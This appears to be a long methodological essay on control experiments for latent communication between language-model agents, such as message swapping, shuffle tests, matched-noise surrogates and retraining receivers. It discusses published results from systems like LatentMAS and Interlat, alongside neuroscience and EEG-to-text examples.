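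Substituting another example's message can hide a channel's entire value when both messages contain the same useful information. In a hypothetical case, a sender studies 50 labelled examples of a rule for sorting objects into two bins, and a receiver sees only the object to be sorted. The receiver is right 50% of the time with no message and 90% of the time with the sender's message. A message that the sender produced for a different object contains the same rule, so accuracy with mismatched messages is also 90% and the pairing effect is zero, even though the receiver could not have done the task without the sender. Substituting messages from a task with a different rule would have revealed the receiver's dependence on the sender.

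Cheng and colleagues argue against taking substitute caches from other tasks. A cache from another benchmark differs from the original in format and statistics as well as content, so a drop in performance would combine the loss of pairing with the effect of unfamiliar input. They accept that mismatched caches carry transferable content, and they report it as part of the generic effect, where they say it belongs. That position is consistent as long as readers don't take a pairing effect of zero to mean that the message was empty.

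An experimenter could recover part of the exact argument by pooling two benchmarks of equal size and exchanging their messages. Across the pool, the receiver would again get the same set of messages in both conditions. However, the prompts and messages would still clash more than they do when messages are swapped within one benchmark.

Zhang and Emu define a measure of task-level information as accuracy with a message from another example in the same benchmark minus accuracy with a message of similar length from a different benchmark, but they report no values for it. Their generic gain of about 8 points on MATH-500 could therefore come from information about the kind of problem, help with the format, or something that any cache would supply.

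### Shuffling to find out how much information is due to chance

Researchers also shuffle messages without running the receiver again. Zhang and Emu do this to test whether a message encodes the correctness of the sender's answer. They estimate the mutual information between the messages and the labels "right" and "wrong", then permute the labels and repeat the estimate. They need the second estimate as a baseline because estimated mutual information is usually above zero even when the variables are independent.

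Mutual information can't be negative, so when its true value is zero, a wrong estimate can only be too high. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves that the usual "plug-in" estimate, which treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities, has a positive bias when the variables are independent.

Suppose a sender has 10 possible messages and observes one of 10 possible states, and the two are unrelated. An experimenter collects 200 samples and counts how often each message occurs with each state. The table has 100 cells, so each should contain two samples on average. In practice some cells have none and others have five, and the plug-in formula treats this unevenness as dependence. The first-order size of the bias, in bits, is

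$$\frac{(10-1)(10-1)}{2\times 200\times\ln 2}=\frac{81}{277}\approx 0.29$$

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives this formula, known as the Miller–Madow correction. The 81 is the number of cells that remain free to vary once the row and column totals are fixed. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) proves a closely related result for successive states of a random process. If the states are independent, twice the sample size times the estimated information in nats (units based on natural logarithms) tends to a chi-square distribution. With 81 degrees of freedom, that distribution has a mean of 81 and a standard deviation of about 12.7, so estimates in the example would typically fall between about 0.25 and 0.34 bits even with no dependence.

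Even this estimate is a little low, because the first-order formula is less accurate with only two samples per cell. If all messages and states are equally common, an exact calculation gives a bias of about 0.34 bits. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take nearly 6,000 samples. In sparser tables the correction fails completely. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports corrected values as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The paper's other corrections also failed, but without such an obvious sign of error.

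Shuffling avoids the formula. The experimenter keeps the 200 messages and the 200 states, pairs them at random, and computes the plug-in estimate again. This removes any real dependence but preserves the sample size and the frequency of every message and state, so the shuffled estimates show how much apparent information arises by chance. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of brain recordings, repeats this 100 times. It subtracts the average shuffled estimate to correct for bias, and counts a cell as informative only if the real estimate exceeds the largest shuffled one.

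*Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* notes that subtracting the shuffled estimate removes too much when the dependence is strong. If each of the 10 messages corresponds to exactly one state, the true information is 3.32 bits. All 200 samples then fall in 10 cells, and the plug-in estimate is nearly right, at about 3.29 bits. The shuffled samples spread over all 100 cells and give about 0.34 bits, so subtraction leaves 2.95. This error hardly matters for a weak channel, where the question is whether there is any information at all.

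To get a p-value from B shuffles, the experimenter counts how many shuffled estimates are at least as large as the real one:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled}\ge\text{real}\}}{B+1}$$

The extra 1 in each place counts the original pairing, which is one of the arrangements that chance could have produced. A permutation test should allow fixed points for the same reason. If messages and states are unrelated, all possible pairings are equally probable, including those that leave some messages where they were, and the real pairing should be compared with all of them. Derangements are therefore wrong for constructing this reference distribution, although they are right for measuring a pairing effect, where every matched message dilutes the control.

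### When single examples can't be shuffled

A permutation test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two variables are unrelated, every order of the samples is equally likely. Separate benchmark questions, each processed in a fresh context, usually meet this condition closely enough, but samples taken one after another from a system that changes over time may not.

Consider two unrelated quantities that drift slowly over n trials. If successive values of each have a correlation of a, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the correlation between the two quantities varies by chance with variance

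$$\text{Var}(r)\approx\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+a^2}{1-a^2}$$

With 200 trials and a = 0.95, the correlation between two unrelated drifting quantities has a standard deviation of 0.31, about the same as with ten independent trials. Shuffling the trials removes the drift and reduces the standard deviation to 0.07. An experimenter who relies on the shuffled data will therefore call any correlation beyond ±0.14 significant, but two unrelated drifting quantities will exceed that about two-thirds of the time.

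Many neuroscientists had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent the value that an animal places on each available action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) disputed this evidence in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*. They simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and compared them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The standard test classified 42% of these neurons as representing an action value, when chance should have produced about 10%. That was the same percentage it had found among neurons simulated to represent action values. The test made similar errors on real recordings, classifying 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as representing values from a task that those animals never did.

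Making the recordings longer by doubling the number of blocks of trials didn't lower the error rate, because the threshold for significance falls as trials accumulate while the drift remains. Shuffling only within blocks didn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't remove all of the slow correlation.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein swapped whole sessions, comparing each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many others. They counted a neuron as representing action values only if the correlation with its own session stood out. The wandering neurons then passed only at chance level, but the test was also less sensitive, detecting 29% of the simulated neurons that did represent action values. In an existing set of recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, the share of neurons that seemed to represent action values fell from 32% to 3.6%.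 *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, as its title suggests, defends the representation against this critique, but it acknowledges that slow fluctuations in both neural activity and action values make a genuine correlation hard to establish.

The error is easy to make with any two slowly changing signals. In 2021, Guido Meijer reported, as satire, that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

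Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested ten methods on simulated drifting signals. The popular circular shift moves a whole series along in time and moves the part that falls off one end to the other. This keeps most of the drift but creates a jump. For example, a series that rises steadily from 1 to 200, shifted by 75 places, runs from 76 to 200 and then drops to 1. The jump makes the shifted series a worse match for another smooth signal, so the unshifted pair seems to match unusually well even when the signals are unrelated. In Harris's simulations, circular shifts produced many more false positives than shifts that didn't join the ends. According to *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026), the test is valid only if cyclic shifts leave the distribution under the null hypothesis unchanged, a condition that drifting signals rarely meet.

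A linear shift avoids the join by discarding data. The experimenter takes the middle of one series and compares it with equally long stretches of the other, at the original time and at a range of earlier and later times. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proves that a conservative version of this test is valid if one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. With 19 shifts in each direction, the original alignment must show a stronger association than all 38 others to be significant at the 5% level. In the neuroscience simulations, the test gave false positives in under 3% of cases and detected real correlations in 89% to 100%.

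Swapping whole sessions also worked, but it needs at least five sessions recorded under the same conditions. Harris's most reliable method applies when the experimenter generated one of the series at random. The experimenter then generates many new series by the same procedure and checks whether the original series is more closely related to the recording than the new ones are.

These remedies also apply to agents that communicate while they are still learning. The sender's and receiver's habits both drift during training, so messages and actions from 200 successive rounds can appear related only because both changed over time. If the states are drawn independently at random each round, as the payoffs were in Lowe and colleagues' game, the experimenter can still shuffle single rounds to test whether messages depend on states, because only one of the two series has to be exchangeable. To test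 whether messages depend on actions, it is safer to repeat the training several times and pair all the messages from one run with the actions from another. The runs needn't have developed the same code, because mutual information is computed separately for each pairing, just as Harris's sessions needn't contain the same neurons.

Slow change in the messages also affects the choice of donor when the experimenter reruns the receiver. In a long exchange between two agents, the previous turn's message contains most of what the current one does. Using it as the donor would yield a pairing effect near zero even if the receiver relied heavily on the shared history. A donor from a different exchange removes both the history and the new information, so the difference between the two results estimates how much the receiver relies on the history.

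## Substituting random messages with matched statistics

A mismatched message keeps every property that real messages from the same benchmark share, and nobody has a complete list of those properties. A substitute built from random numbers has only the properties that the experimenter gave it. The best argument for random substitutes is that each one therefore tests a hypothesis the experimenter can write down in advance, such as that the receiver responds only to the mean and covariance of the message. To test this, the experimenter gives the receiver random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real messages. If accuracy falls, the hypothesis is false, and if accuracy stays the same, the experiment gives no reason to think that the receiver uses anything else.

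An experimenter can also run several such controls, each more like real messages than the last, and see how much resemblance the receiver needs.

### Surrogate data

Physicists have long used this reasoning to study irregular signals. James Theiler and colleagues set it out in 1992 under the name "surrogate data", and Thomas Schreiber and Andreas Schmitz later refined it. A typical use is to test whether a fluctuating signal comes from a nonlinear system, perhaps a chaotic one, or could have come from linearly filtered noise. The mean and the power spectrum (the signal's strength at each frequency) describe filtered Gaussian noise completely, so the researcher generates random series with the same mean and spectrum as the recording. The researcher then compares them with the recording on another measure, such as how well past values predict the next one.

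Phase randomisation produces these series in three steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the recording, which expresses it as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude and a phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts.
2. Keep the amplitudes and replace each phase with a random angle.
3. Add the waves together again.

For a recording with an odd number of values, n, the result is

$$\tilde x_t=\bar x+\sum_{k=1}^{(n-1)/2}A_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{n}+\phi_k\right),\qquad \phi_k\ \text{uniform on}\ [0,2\pi)$$

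The amplitudes determine how strongly each value correlates with earlier values, so the surrogate fluctuates as quickly or slowly as the recording. The surrogate loses any pattern that depended on how the waves lined up. With 19 surrogates, the recording would be the most predictable of the 20 series by chance only 5% of the time.

A sum of many waves with random phases has roughly Gaussian values. If the recording has sharp spikes or only positive values, it will differ from its surrogates for that reason alone. Amplitude adjustment deals with this:

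1. Draw n Gaussian numbers and arrange them in the rank order of the recording, so that the largest number goes where the recording has its largest value, and so on down.
2. Randomise the phases of this Gaussian series.
3. Arrange the recording's own values in the rank order of the result.

If the recording is 1, 2, 8, 3 and the second step gives 0.4, −1.1, 0.2, 1.3, the surrogate is 3, 1, 2, 8. It contains exactly the original values, but the reordering disturbs the spectrum a little. An iterated version alternates between restoring the spectrum and restoring the values until the order stops changing.

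A message with several positions is a series of vectors, so the method could apply to latent channels too. Adding the same random angle to the phases of all dimensions at a given frequency preserves the correlations between dimensions. The resulting noise would change from one position to the next as smoothly as a real message does. The experiments below mostly use simpler noise that is independent across positions.

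### Levels of matching

Suppose that a message has a vector h_t at each position t, and let z stand for independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Researchers can match real messages more or less closely:

| What the substitute matches | How to generate it |
|---|---|
| One mean and variance for the whole message | $\tilde h_{ti}=\mu+\sigma z_{ti}$ |
| Mean and variance of each dimension i | $\tilde h_{ti}=\mu_i+\sigma_i z_{ti}$ |
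| Mean and full covariance | $\tilde h_t=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}z_t$ |
| Mean and covariance, by random rotation | $\tilde h_t=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_t-\mu)$ |
| Spectrum of a matrix that produces messages | $\tilde W=USV^{\top}$, with S from the real matrix and U, V random rotations |

Σ is the covariance matrix, and Σ^{1/2} is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. Multiplying independent noise by Σ^{1/2} gives it covariance Σ^{1/2}Σ^{1/2} = Σ. In the last row, "spectrum" refers to a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions), not to frequencies.

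Matching each dimension separately can produce very unrealistic messages. Suppose two dimensions both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Real messages lie close to the line where the two values are equal. The point (1, 1) is about one standard deviation from the centre in its direction, while (1, −1) is about 4.5 standard deviations away and hardly ever occurs. Noise that matches only the separate variances produces both points equally often. Noise that matches the full covariance avoids this problem.

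The random rotation Q differs from the other controls because it transforms the real message. It first rescales the message so that every direction has the same variance, then rotates it randomly and restores the original covariance. Anyone who knew Q could undo this. The rotation also preserves the distances between positions, as measured after the rescaling, so positions that were alike remain alike. The receiver loses the vectors' original directions, which it cannot recover without training.

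Even a perfect match of mean and covariance can miss important features of the real messages. Suppose a message is a single number, +1 for yes and −1 for no, with both equally common. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, so the matched substitute is a draw from a standard normal distribution. A receiver that uses the sign is right every time with real messages, and half the time with either random messages or messages from unrelated examples.

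Suppose that the receiver produces nonsense unless the number is within 0.1 of +1 or −1, because it has only ever received such values. A normal draw falls in those ranges only 9.7% of the time, so the receiver is right about 5% of the time. Random messages now lower accuracy by 95 points and mismatched ones by 50. The other 45 points come from the unfamiliar values, and an experimenter who ran only the random control couldn't tell the two losses apart.

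### Matching each message to itself

The experimenter also has to decide which messages to compute the statistics from. They can compute a single mean and covariance from all the messages pooled together, or compute them separately from each message that the noise will replace. Per-message statistics preserve differences in scale between messages, but they leave some information about the original message in the control.

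Suppose a sender transmits 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for yes and on −1 for no. Replacing each message with noise that has the pooled mean of 0 removes all information about the answer. If the noise instead has each message's own mean, it is still centred on +1 or −1, and a receiver that averages the 100 numbers will be right practically every time. The experimenter could correctly conclude that only the mean matters, but not that the channel carries nothing specific to the example, because the sender encodes the answer in the mean.

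Real latent messages probably leak in this way. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that, in a four-agent system, a linear boundary separates the hidden states of different tasks almost perfectly. If all of a message's vectors lie on one side of such a boundary, so does their average. Noise with the same mean as the message would therefore still identify the task.

Cheng and colleagues match each random cache to the real cache for the same example. At every layer, they match the mean and variance of the keys and, separately, those of the values. For a model with 36 layers, each random cache therefore depends on 144 numbers computed from the real one. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* instead appears to match statistics pooled across the messages in each round of communication, which removes the individual message's scale.

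Full covariance brings another difficulty, which is that researchers rarely have enough data to estimate it. Take 500 messages, each a vector with 4,096 dimensions. The estimate uses each message's deviation from the average, and these deviations add up to zero, so the last follows from the other 499. The covariance matrix therefore has a rank of at most 499, and noise generated from it doesn't vary at all in the remaining 3,597 directions. One can write each random vector as

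$$\tilde x=\bar x+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,(x_i-\bar x)$$

where the x_i are the real messages and the g_i are independent standard normal numbers. In other words, the "noise" is a random blend of real messages.

The usual remedy, adding a little variance in every direction, may make the substitute less realistic. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* also reports that the vast majority of the space is effectively unused, so real messages may have almost no variance in most directions.

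### Interlat's variants on ALFWorld

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these levels on one system, Interlat. As the sender writes a plan, Interlat collects the sender's last-layer hidden state before each token. A small trained adapter processes these vectors and inserts them into the receiver's input, where word vectors would normally go. The receiver then has 20 steps to complete a household task in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which it issues commands such as "open" and "take". The "seen" tasks take place in rooms from the training set and the "unseen" tasks in new ones.

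The figures below are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, with seen tasks first.

| Message | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 70.48 / 65.42 | 61.19 / 57.46 | 70.71 / 70.90 |
| None | 62.14 / 62.19 | 50.48 / 44.03 | 63.57 / 58.40 |
| From another task | 61.43 / 61.94 | 53.57 / 47.01 | 65.00 / 63.43 |
| Real plus noise with its covariance, half strength | 64.29 / 60.95 | 53.33 / 46.77 | 64.29 / 65.68 |
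| The same, full strength | 63.81 / 63.68 | 53.10 / 44.53 | 58.57 / 64.93 |
| White noise (mean 0, variance 1) | 61.90 / 61.19 | 57.38 / 57.21 | 61.43 / 64.93 |
| Noise with matched covariance, mean 0 | 60.00 / 61.94 | 13.81 / 13.18 | 57.86 / 66.42 |
| Noise with matched covariance and mean | 65.71 / 64.93 | 44.52 / 34.33 | 60.71 / 64.93 |
| Random rotation | 57.86 / 63.68 | 59.05 / 51.99 | 57.86 / 63.44 |

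For the 7B model on unseen tasks, noise with the right mean and covariance scored 64.93, against 65.42 for real messages. The Qwen scores in the table are all consistent with three runs over ALFWorld's standard test sets, which have 140 seen and 134 unseen tasks. If so, the two scores correspond to 261 and 263 successes out of 402, and the receiver succeeded 250 times with no message. Real messages added only 13 successes, which is too few to show which of their properties helped, or that the receiver needs only the mean and covariance.

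On seen tasks the same comparison is 276 against 296 successes out of 420, a gap of 4.8 points. If every episode were independent, the 95% margin of error on this gap would be about 6.3 points. But the three runs repeat the same 140 tasks, so the true margin may be wider, up to about 11 points if the runs always agreed. Comparing the results task by task could narrow it. The 8.3-point difference between real messages and none is also less certain than it looks, because the spread over runs that Du and colleagues report for real messages, about one point, doesn't account for the choice of tasks.

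The effect on the 0.5B model is much too large for such doubts. With covariance-matched noise, removing the mean cut the score on seen tasks from 44.52 to 13.81, or from 187 successes to 58. The receiver succeeded 212 times with no message, so both kinds of noise hurt performance, and noise without the mean hurt it far more. This receiver seems to need the mean to function once vectors are in that part of its input. That doesn't hold for all models, since the Llama receiver did slightly better without the mean on unseen tasks.

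Du and colleagues say that performance is worse with covariance-matched noise and random rotations than with messages from other tasks, and they take this as evidence that the receiver is sensitive to "meaningful latent geometry". Their table supports this only in part. It allows 18 comparisons between those variants and messages from another task. The noise or rotation scored lower in nine of them, higher in eight and the same in one. Real messages, by contrast, beat messages from other tasks in all six columns, by 3.5 to 10.5 points. (The training loss rewarded the receiver for treating the two differently.)

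The noise also retains more of the original message than its name suggests. Du and colleagues compute the covariance from "the original H", where H is a single message. The compressed messages they tested elsewhere had 128 positions, or 28.8% of the full length, so a full message has about 444. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions. The covariance of one message therefore has a rank of at most about 443, and each "random" vector is the average of the sender's plan plus a linear combination of vectors from that plan. A receiver that did well on this noise might still be using information about its own task.

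The low rank also causes a problem for random rotation, because the formula uses Σ^{-1/2}, which doesn't exist for such a matrix. One can substitute a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variance. But if Q rotates the message through all 3,584 dimensions, most of the message ends up in directions that the last step sets to zero. On average only 443/3,584 of the variance remains, or about 12%. To preserve the covariance, Q must rotate the message only within the 443 directions that have variance.

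With the 0.5B model on unseen tasks, white noise gave 230 successes and real messages gave 231. Du and colleagues list white noise among the variants that add noise to the real message, but they also describe it as a control drawn from a standard normal distribution. If they added it to the message, the result shows only that the receiver still worked despite noise that may have been small compared with the message. If they replaced the message with it, noise worked about as well as the sender's plan, and the channel's 13-point gain over silence on those tasks did not come from the message's content.

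### Random caches in LatentMAS

Cheng and colleagues' random caches match only the mean and variance of each set of keys and values. With such a cache, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered none of 2,500 MedQA questions correctly. On GSM8K it scored between 0% and 0.4% in each of five runs, although it scored about 93% with a cache of zeros. The other Qwen3 models also scored below 2% on every benchmark.

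As with Nemo's zeroed caches, missing information can't explain scores this low. MedQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would be right on about 625 of the 2,500. To get none right, the receiver must have almost entirely stopped producing readable answers.

Cheng and colleagues use the collapse as evidence of what they call causal coupling, meaning that the cache affects the receiver's computation. The collapse rules out a disconnected channel as the reason mismatched caches made little difference. It doesn't show that the receiver can tell one real cache from another, because swapping one real cache for another is a far smaller change than replacing it with noise.

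The attention formula may explain why noise does much more damage than zeros. A random key's score varies with the query, while a zeroed key's score is always 0. If the random scores have a standard deviation of 3, the expected exponential of each is e^{4.5}, or about 90, so 500 random positions add about 45,000 to the softmax denominator, where 500 zeroed positions add 500. A real token with a score of 8 then keeps about 6% of the weight, compared with 86% against the zeros. The random positions also add random values to the output.

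Matching the variance may make this worse. Suppose 998 of 1,000 numbers are split equally between +1 and −1, and the other two are 500. The standard deviation is about 22. Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance has no values near 500, but its typical value is about 20 times as large as the original's. If real caches contain a few extreme values, as the hidden states of many language models do, matched noise will be far too large almost everywhere. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A simple test would be to match each dimension separately, provided the extreme values stay in the same dimensions.

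Random messages don't always cause this kind of collapse. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* trained a small channel for a task the receiver can't do alone. On its smaller model, accuracy was 72.9% with matched messages and 9.3% with mismatched ones. The paper reports that random messages, zeros and the receiver's own message all left accuracy near chance. When every substitute gives about the same result as silence, the drop is much less likely to be due to unfamiliar input.

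### Noise that beats the real message

*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied noise to a smaller part of LatentMAS than Cheng and colleagues, who replaced the whole cache, including the positions for the agents' prompts. *LatentLens* replaced only the vectors that the model feeds back to itself during the latent steps, of which there were 20 for each agent before the last.

The Gaussian noise had the same length as the real vectors. Another control shuffled each vector's dimensions, which keeps its length and exact set of values. A further condition kept the earlier agents' prompts in the cache but had no latent steps. The figures are average accuracies over seven benchmarks in maths, science, medicine and programming.

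| Vectors in the latent steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No latent steps | 79.16% | 81.64% |
| Real | 72.92% | 64.20% |
| Zeros | 78.93% | 82.59% |
| Gaussian noise of equal length | 43.18% | 81.43% |
| Real, with dimensions shuffled | 45.39% | 81.98% |

With the 4B model, real vectors beat noise by about 30 points, but the receiver did better still without any latent steps. The real vectors are therefore harmful, though less so than noise. A researcher who compared only real vectors and noise would have strong grounds to reject the hypothesis that only the length of the vectors matters, but might also wrongly conclude that the latent steps help.

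The 8B model scored 17 points higher with noise than with the real vectors, and about the same as with no latent steps. Most of the gap comes from two programming benchmarks, on which accuracy with the real vectors fell by about 50 points and the model often wrote invalid code. These scores come from a single run, so the differences of a point or so between zeros, noise and shuffled vectors mean little.

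This noise barely affected the same 8B model that collapsed on Cheng and colleagues' random caches. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues put their noise in at the first layer. The model then processes it as it would a word, rescaling it at each layer, so the resulting keys and values are of a fairly normal size. Cheng and colleagues wrote noise straight into the keys and values at every layer, which also overwrote the positions that held the prompts. Random messages in different experiments may therefore disturb a model in very different ways, even when both papers call them matched.

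### The alignment matrix

The 8B model's trouble with real vectors seems to come from the fixed matrix that LatentMAS applies to each hidden state before feeding it back. A language model has a table of input vectors, W_in, with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and a table of output vectors, W_out, which it compares with the final hidden state to choose the next token. Zou and colleagues assume that a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum of output vectors. They want the same weighted sum of input vectors, so they need a matrix that turns each output vector into the corresponding input vector as nearly as possible:

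$$W_a=\arg\min_W\lVert W_{\text{out}}W-W_{\text{in}}\rVert\approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}$$

where † marks the pseudo-inverse.

In some models, including Qwen3-4B, the two tables are the same, so the best matrix is the identity, which changes nothing. In models with separate tables, including Qwen3-8B, the fit is poor. Yang and colleagues measured the remaining error relative to the size of W_in and got 0.919 for the 8B model. A matrix of zeros would score 1. In terms of squared size, the alignment matrix reproduces only about 16% of the input table.

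Replacing the matrix with the identity raised the 8B model's average accuracy from 64.20% to 81.47% but barely changed the 4B model's. When Yang and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through the matrix, the 8B model scored 76.54%, compared with 81.43% when they inserted noise after the matrix. Neither kind of noise contains information about the question, so the matrix itself appears to cause some of the accuracy loss. But the two conditions used separate random draws, and the gap is under five points.

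*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, presented at ICML in 2026, made the same substitution on three reasoning benchmarks and found no statistically significant drop in accuracy on any. It calls the matrix "trained", although the formula computes it directly from the model's existing tables. The result means little if the model's two tables are identical, because the experiment then replaces the identity with itself. If the tables are separate, the absence of a significant drop is compatible with the large improvement that Yang and colleagues found.

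The study also used a random matrix with the same spectrum as the real one. It stretches vectors by the same factors but in random directions, which tests whether only the amount of stretching matters. When the two tables are the same, every factor is 1 and the random matrix is a pure rotation. In 2,560 dimensions, the size of Qwen3-4B's hidden states, the cosine of the angle between a vector and its randomly rotated version is typically about 0.02, so the new direction is almost unrelated to the old one.

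On code generation, the random matrix beat the real one. If the model has separate tables, this fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which the real vectors hurt performance mainly on programming and noise hardly hurt it. According to the study, latent collaboration still beat a single agent on code, but agents that exchanged text did substantially better. On maths and science, the system did at least as well with no transfer between agents.

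## Training the receiver on the substitute

LatentMAS receivers could answer most of the questions without any message, but they did very badly when given random caches. A receiver that has never been exposed to a substitute may fail simply because the substitute is unfamiliar, even if it matches real messages on a few statistics. Training a second receiver on the substitute from the beginning rules out this explanation.

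Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a network's accuracy can fall because its input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Only 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost therefore reflect information that a network could no longer get from the photographs.

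They call the procedure "remove and retrain", and designed it to judge methods that claim to find the most important pixels in an image. For a channel, it would go like this:

1. Start two receivers from the same weights. Train one on matched messages and the other on the substitute, with the same examples and the same number of steps.
2. Test each receiver on the kind of message it met in training.
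3. Repeat with several random seeds, because two training runs produce slightly different receivers even from identical data. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks per condition.

LatentMAS involves no training, so an experimenter would have to fine-tune both copies of the solver, and the result would describe the fine-tuned solvers.

### A new receiver may find another source

The main objection is that retraining produces a different receiver, which may get the same information from somewhere else. The 63.53% figure is an example, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a new network can learn to manage with one in ten. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of a feature is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in the procedure's scores, related to how blurry the maps of important pixels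 are. Redundancy may be part of the reason, because a network can fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours more easily than a whole missing patch.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration in favour of retraining also illustrates the objection to it. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained any trace of the answer, and removed the other 12 first. A linear model fitted to the original data quickly lost accuracy, while models refitted after each removal lost none until the four began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues treat the original model's loss of accuracy as a false alarm, but that model did depend on the 12 features. All 16 contained the same strong disturbance, and the model could use the 12 to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. The refitted model learned to cancel the disturbance using the four alone.

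In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch argued against testing a fixed model on shuffled inputs. They pointed out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records gender produces pregnant men, and a model's predictions about them are guesswork. They also simulated a quantity that depended on nine features, five of which had a weight of 1. Two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When Hooker and Mentch shuffled one feature at a time in random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

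Retraining after the shuffle pushed the pair down instead. Suppose a linear model uses standardised features, and one with weight β has a correlation of ρ with one other feature and none with the rest. Dropping it and refitting the model raises the mean squared error by

$$\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$$

At ρ = 0.9, this is 19% of the value for an uncorrelated feature of the same weight, because the other feature in the pair supplies most of the same information. At ρ = 1, it is zero.

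The same thing happens when a message overlaps with the receiver's own input. Let X be that input, M the matched message and Y the correct answer. If one scores receivers by the log probability they give to the answer, an ideal receiver trained on matched messages has an expected loss of H(Y | X, M), where H is entropy. An ideal receiver trained on messages from random other examples learns to ignore them and has an expected loss of H(Y | X). The difference is

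$$H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,M)=I(Y;M\mid X)$$

In LatentMAS, this is zero by construction. The planner computes its cache from the question, which the solver also has, so a solver with unlimited computing power could work out everything in the cache. If matched caches help a real solver, it is because the planner has already done work that the solver would otherwise have to do, or would fail to do.

Tests with a fixed receiver and a retrained one measure different things. In an invented example, a receiver that has learned to copy the sender's arithmetic gets 90% right with matched messages and 40% with mismatched ones. A second receiver, trained on mismatched messages, learns to do the sums itself and gets 88%. The first receiver depends on its messages for 50 points, but the channel adds only two points to what the model could have learned without it. The two-point gain is the relevant figure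 for a developer deciding whether to build the channel, while the 50-point drop matters to someone who wants to know whether a bad message could mislead the deployed system.

Statisticians have a third option: restricting the shuffle to plausible combinations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose several ways to do this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. For a channel, the experimenter would choose a substitute that could have accompanied the receiver's input. This works if the sender has private information, because the same question can then go with different facts. It doesn't work for LatentMAS, where only the right cache is consistent with the question, so every mismatched cache creates an impossible combination of the kind Hooker and Mentch describe.

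### Two ways to silence Interlat

Du and colleagues' results for Interlat allow both comparisons. They tested the receiver with the message removed from its input, apparently without retraining it. They also trained separate models from the same starting weights to do the household tasks without a plan from another agent. The table shows by how many percentage points the receiver with real messages outperformed each of these.

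| Model and tasks | Gain over the receiver with its message removed | Gain over a model trained without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seen | 8.34 | 4.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unseen | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, seen | 10.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, unseen | 13.43 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, seen | 7.14 | 3.53 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, unseen | 12.50 | 0.56 |

The average gain falls from 9.2 points to 3.8. More than half of the apparent benefit was a drop in performance caused by removing something the receiver had learned to rely on. Most of the figures in the right-hand column are also small enough to be due to chance, because each set has so few tasks.

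### Reading sentences from brain signals

The best-known use of training on noise comes from attempts to produce text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The sender is a person reading a sentence, and the receiver is a language model that has to produce the sentence from the recording. After several systems had reported promising scores, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained the same kinds of model on either EEG or random numbers and tested each model on both kinds of input.

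The experiments used the ZuCo recordings, made while people read film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The scores below are for two of the three language models. They are BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | T5 | BART, given the correct previous words | T5, given the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
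| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 16.64 | 39.31 | 43.50 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 15.42 | 39.34 | 43.53 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 15.95 | 39.67 | 43.47 |
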